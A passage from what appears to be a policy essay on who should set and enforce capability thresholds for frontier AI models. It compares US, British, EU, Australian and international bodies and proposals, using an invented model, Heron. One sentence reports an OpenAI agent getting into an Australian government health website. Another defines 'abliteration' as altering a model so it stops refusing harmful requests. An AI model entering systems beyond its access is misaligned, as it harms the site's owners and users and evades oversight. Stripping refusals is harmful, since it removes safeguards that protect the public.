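CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, still has no permanent head. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. In November the Associated Press said the centre's staff were reporting to the White House. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the story, attributes this to two anonymous former officials, who described the arrangement as informal. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

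The American centre certainly needs money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at $15 million, just over a sixth of AISI's, because it includes half of a two-year loan. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

AISI cannot block a release either, but developers evidently use its work. Transformer found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI, the American centre. The reports probably understate CAISI's contribution, since some of its findings may be secret. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

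AISI's influence comes from finding problems that developers want to fix, so it is weaker when the fix would mean cancelling a product. AISI's work on Fable also did not keep the model available in Britain after the Commerce Department acted. The order, as Anthropic described it, would have applied to AISI's foreign testers too, unless officials made an exception. Conner adds that outsiders do not know whether the secret framework lets companies share models with other governments. If it does not, AISI could lose much of its influence.

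### Who gained a settled answer

The June order settled for 18 days whether Anthropic could offer Fable. Anthropic obeyed although it thought the order was wrong. An arbiter needs that kind of compliance from developers, and SAFA, the industry's planned standards body, would struggle to get it. The government also acted quickly, and an immediate shutdown would have been very valuable if Fable had really been about to cause a disaster.

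The order settled very little for other developers. They could not tell whether one narrow workaround was enough to take a model off the market, so each new model might need its own negotiation, which settling the threshold centrally is supposed to avoid. The largest developers may now know more, if the framework they discussed with the White House contains a clear threshold. Smaller companies don't have even that possible guidance, and customers cannot judge how likely they are to lose a model they depend on.

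The government also did not settle who has the last word, so the United States has tested central power but not a single arbiter. The NSA director rules on cyber capability, but the Commerce Department can still block a model, and the president's advisers can apparently persuade the department to change its decision.

The year's events are still a warning for anyone designing a government agency, because officials largely ignored CAISI even though it had skilled staff and access to unreleased models. A law could require such a centre to publish its findings, and require the White House to answer them in writing before overruling it. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and have promised more oversight, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the new majority does not take over until January. A company finishing a model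 in December 2026 still has no public federal threshold to compare it with.

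## Whether one body can bind developers in many countries

If Congress created an American arbiter, a developer that sells worldwide would still answer to other governments. Suppose the American body set the threshold for Heron, the invented model, at 20 percentage points of uplift, while the European Commission set it at 15 and Australia at 10. If Heron's measured uplift were 17 points, its developer could release it freely in the United States but would need extra safeguards in Europe and Australia. If the three authorities also prescribed different laboratory tests, the developer might have to defend three different measurements.

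A company that wants to sell one version everywhere has to meet the strictest threshold, here 10 points. But someone could use Heron to start an epidemic from a country that allows 20 points, and the disease would spread to countries that allow only 10. The public's safety therefore depends heavily on the laxest country with a capable developer. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues warned that national regulation may for this reason fail to control AI's risks even inside the country that adopts it.

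One government can sometimes cut off everyone's access to a model. The American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos worldwide. At a G7 summit the following week, President Macron of France said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", SecurityWeek reported. Although the American government can keep an American model out of France, it has no power to make France admit one.

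### Who claims authority now

The European Commission has the strongest legal claim over foreign developers. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission caught one violation in four, a fine of 3 per cent would deter only violations that earned a company less than 0.75 per cent of its annual revenue. The threat of losing the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

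The Commission has not set a threshold like Heron's 20 points. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, under which each developer defines its own "systemic risk tiers". The developer must base the tiers on capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Heron's developer could set tiers at 10 and 20 points while a competitor set them at 15 and 40.

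The Commission could object to either proposal. If it did so consistently and published its reasons, developers would learn what it would accept, and it would become the arbiter for the European market without announcing a numerical threshold. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge whether it will use them that way. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it, so the company must show by other means that it complies.

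Australia plans its own regulator. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the government's 10 November announcement, lists six duties for "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. They would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise. The government has not said which companies the rules would cover, what counts as a serious risk or when the duties would begin.

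The announcement came with the results of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. A foreign company's model had harmed Australians, who had no say in how the company tested it. This helps explain why governments that do not host a leading developer want powers of their own.

The day before, Macron had hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers for discussions that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results, and a shared public repository. These promises would make tests much easier to compare. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country still decides which standards apply. The text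 is also not binding, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, approved of the text but told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

Governments have published different lists of who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies that include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so some governments may have joined late, but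 the British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions only that the prime minister joined the call. The wording also differs, as the Dutch text and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian text does not.

The American treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. BetaKit questions how much the Call can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI. The non-signatories also change from one declaration to the next. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, China signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government thought the text too vague about global governance, and the American government reportedly disliked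 its emphasis on multilateralism.

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. As China first described it, the organisation would widen developing countries' access to AI and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. This coordinating role would not give it the authority to decide what those rules and standards should be.

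China and the United States also talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help either government warn the other about an accident, but such talks do not settle any threshold.

Government testing institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members could plausibly agree on a common laboratory test, but not a binding one. Britain wants to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and Canada's prime minister has welcomed the plan, according to the elbalad.news article *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي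 بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

### Would one central institution do better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined this question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms control agreements. They wrote about AI governance in general, before any developer had a safety framework.

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" identifies two main advantages of a central institution. First, it would have more political power than several small ones. The World Trade Organization has had such power over environmental treaties, whose negotiators avoided conflict with its trade rules. Second, it would be more efficient, because governments would not have to send experts to many overlapping meetings. Small countries and charities would benefit most, since they can't afford to follow every forum.

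But central institutions tend to be slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note that a round of tariff negotiations among 19 countries took 8 months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months among 125 countries. Even 8 months is a long time for AI, since the length of software tasks that models can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. A central institution can also adapt badly when conditions change, and if one company or country captures it, there may be no other institution to turn to.

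Governments also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules deter some of them from joining. Suppose five developers in five countries each have a 0.2 chance of setting a threshold that is too lax. A strict treaty halves that chance to 0.1, but only three countries join. A looser treaty leaves it at 0.2, and all five join. Under either treaty, one ruling applies to every member.

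| Treaty | At least one developer too lax | Expected number too lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, three members | 42% | 0.7 |
| Looser, five members | 20% | 1 |

The looser treaty is better for biology, where one lax developer may be enough to cause a disaster, while the strict one is better for ordinary cybercrime, where harm accumulates over many incidents. Governments could therefore reasonably want a treaty with many members on biological weapons and a stricter one with fewer members on cyberattacks.

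Cihon, Maas and Kemp are more ambivalent about forum shopping, in which a government or company takes its case to whichever body is likely to favour it. Rich countries did this when they moved negotiations on intellectual property into the trade talks of the 1980s. But when disarmament talks stalled in the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines negotiated a treaty elsewhere. A single AI arbiter would stop Heron's developer from looking for a lenient authority, but it would also leave a worried government with nowhere else to go if the arbiter were deadlocked.

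Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a central institution's design matters most, and that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. They expected fragmentation to continue for some time and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies learned to work together. The Paris Call's plan for comparable results is a modest sign that some of them might do so.

Ho and colleagues divide the work among four possible institutions. The one closest to an arbiter, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They doubt that its standards could keep up with AI and see no easy way to persuade countries to join. Another is a scientific commission like the UN's climate panel. It could estimate, for instance, how many people a year would attempt a biological attack, and leave governments to decide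 how much risk to accept. Countries that would not obey a foreign ruling on Heron might still use such an estimate.

### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition needs no central institution, as aviation shows. Before the 2025 summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed a version in *AI risk thresholds*. National regulators would apply common international thresholds, and once one country with adequate laws had declared a model low-risk, it could enter another country's market without further procedures.

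A country gives up more control by recognising another country's verdict than by recognising only its measurement. If Australia accepted an American verdict that Heron was acceptable at 17 points, it would in effect give up its own threshold of 10. If it accepted only the measurement, it could still require safeguards. The developer would save money either way, because one trial with 200 novices would serve three markets that might otherwise require separate trials with 600 novices in total.

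A country that accepts another's measurements needs to agree with it only on the test. Accepting another's verdicts works only where the thresholds match, and it lets a developer go first to the most lenient regulator whose verdict other countries will accept. Either practice can spread one authority's mistake to every country that relies on that authority, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### A floor with national additions

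Governments could also agree on a common floor, such as 20 points. CFG would start with interim thresholds in words, based on expert judgement, and turn them into numbers as the evidence improved. Each country would design its own regulator, as in civil nuclear power.

The floor would protect people from a foreign developer that preferred 40 points, but it would do little for a country that wanted 10, since attackers could still use Heron from abroad. A country with a cautious public would probably gain more by persuading others to lower the floor than by lowering its own threshold. Its own threshold would still help if new evidence emerged and the other members were slow to act.

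### Market access as leverage

TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, considers penalties essential to enforcing a minimum standard. He thinks the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. He calls a voluntary standard "only a suggestion".

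Trager and colleagues designed such a penalty for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in 2023. Their scheme, called jurisdictional certification, would work as follows:

1. Governments create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for how countries oversee AI.
2. The organisation certifies countries whose oversight meets those standards. It does not certify companies or models.
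3. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

Because the organisation would inspect regulators, it might not need to see Heron's weights or any classified test results. Governments would find that easier to accept than foreign inspectors inside their companies. But the organisation would settle less than an arbiter would, since two certified regulators could still disagree about Heron where the minimum standards allowed it.

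The leverage depends on where a company earns its money. A developer with a yearly profit of $2 billion, 40 per cent of it from certified countries, would lose $800 million if excluded, so it would want its government to join even if the required safeguards cost $300 million. If only 5 per cent of its profit came from those countries, it would lose $100 million and would rather stay out. Developers in China and the United States have large home markets, so the threat of exclusion is weakest in the two countries that matter most. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would also have to give up many of the best models, and some would surely refuse.

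A small country acting alone has even less leverage. A company might leave Australia if the cost of complying exceeded its Australian profits. Australia can reduce that risk by asking for evidence that companies already prepare for the European Commission. The import ban is also hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from a finished product which AI model helped design it.

Countries that buy AI but do not build it have the least say. TechCentral makes this complaint about Hassabis's plan. The plan would test models of any origin but gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach them. An international organisation could give such countries a vote, though the countries with the developers and chips would still have most of the bargaining power.

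### Developers and models outside the agreement

Neither mutual recognition nor a common minimum standard binds a developer whose government does not take part. Member countries can make access to their markets conditional on compliance, but this influences only developers that want to sell there. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, rejects the premise and argues that security comes from broad access to AI. He released his company's latest model openly.

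Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" (altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but they promise only to recognise the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models.

Governments could act earlier by restricting the chips an outsider needs to train a dangerous model. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already limit sales of advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, so chip controls can delay outsiders but probably can't exclude them for long.

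Delaying a model's release can still help. If members of an agreement held back a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders could use it to repair their systems until an open-weight model caught up, about four months later by Mozilla's estimate. The same delay would help much less against a biological threat, because four months is little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

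For biology, an agreement that leaves out China or the United States would have a serious gap. Ho and colleagues thought that monitoring compliance between rival powers would be very hard, but that the rivals might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. A floor limited to biological weapons would give them the clearest common interest, since neither country could keep an epidemic out. But nobody yet has an adequate test in biology, so a joint laboratory trial may be a more realistic first agreement than a threshold.
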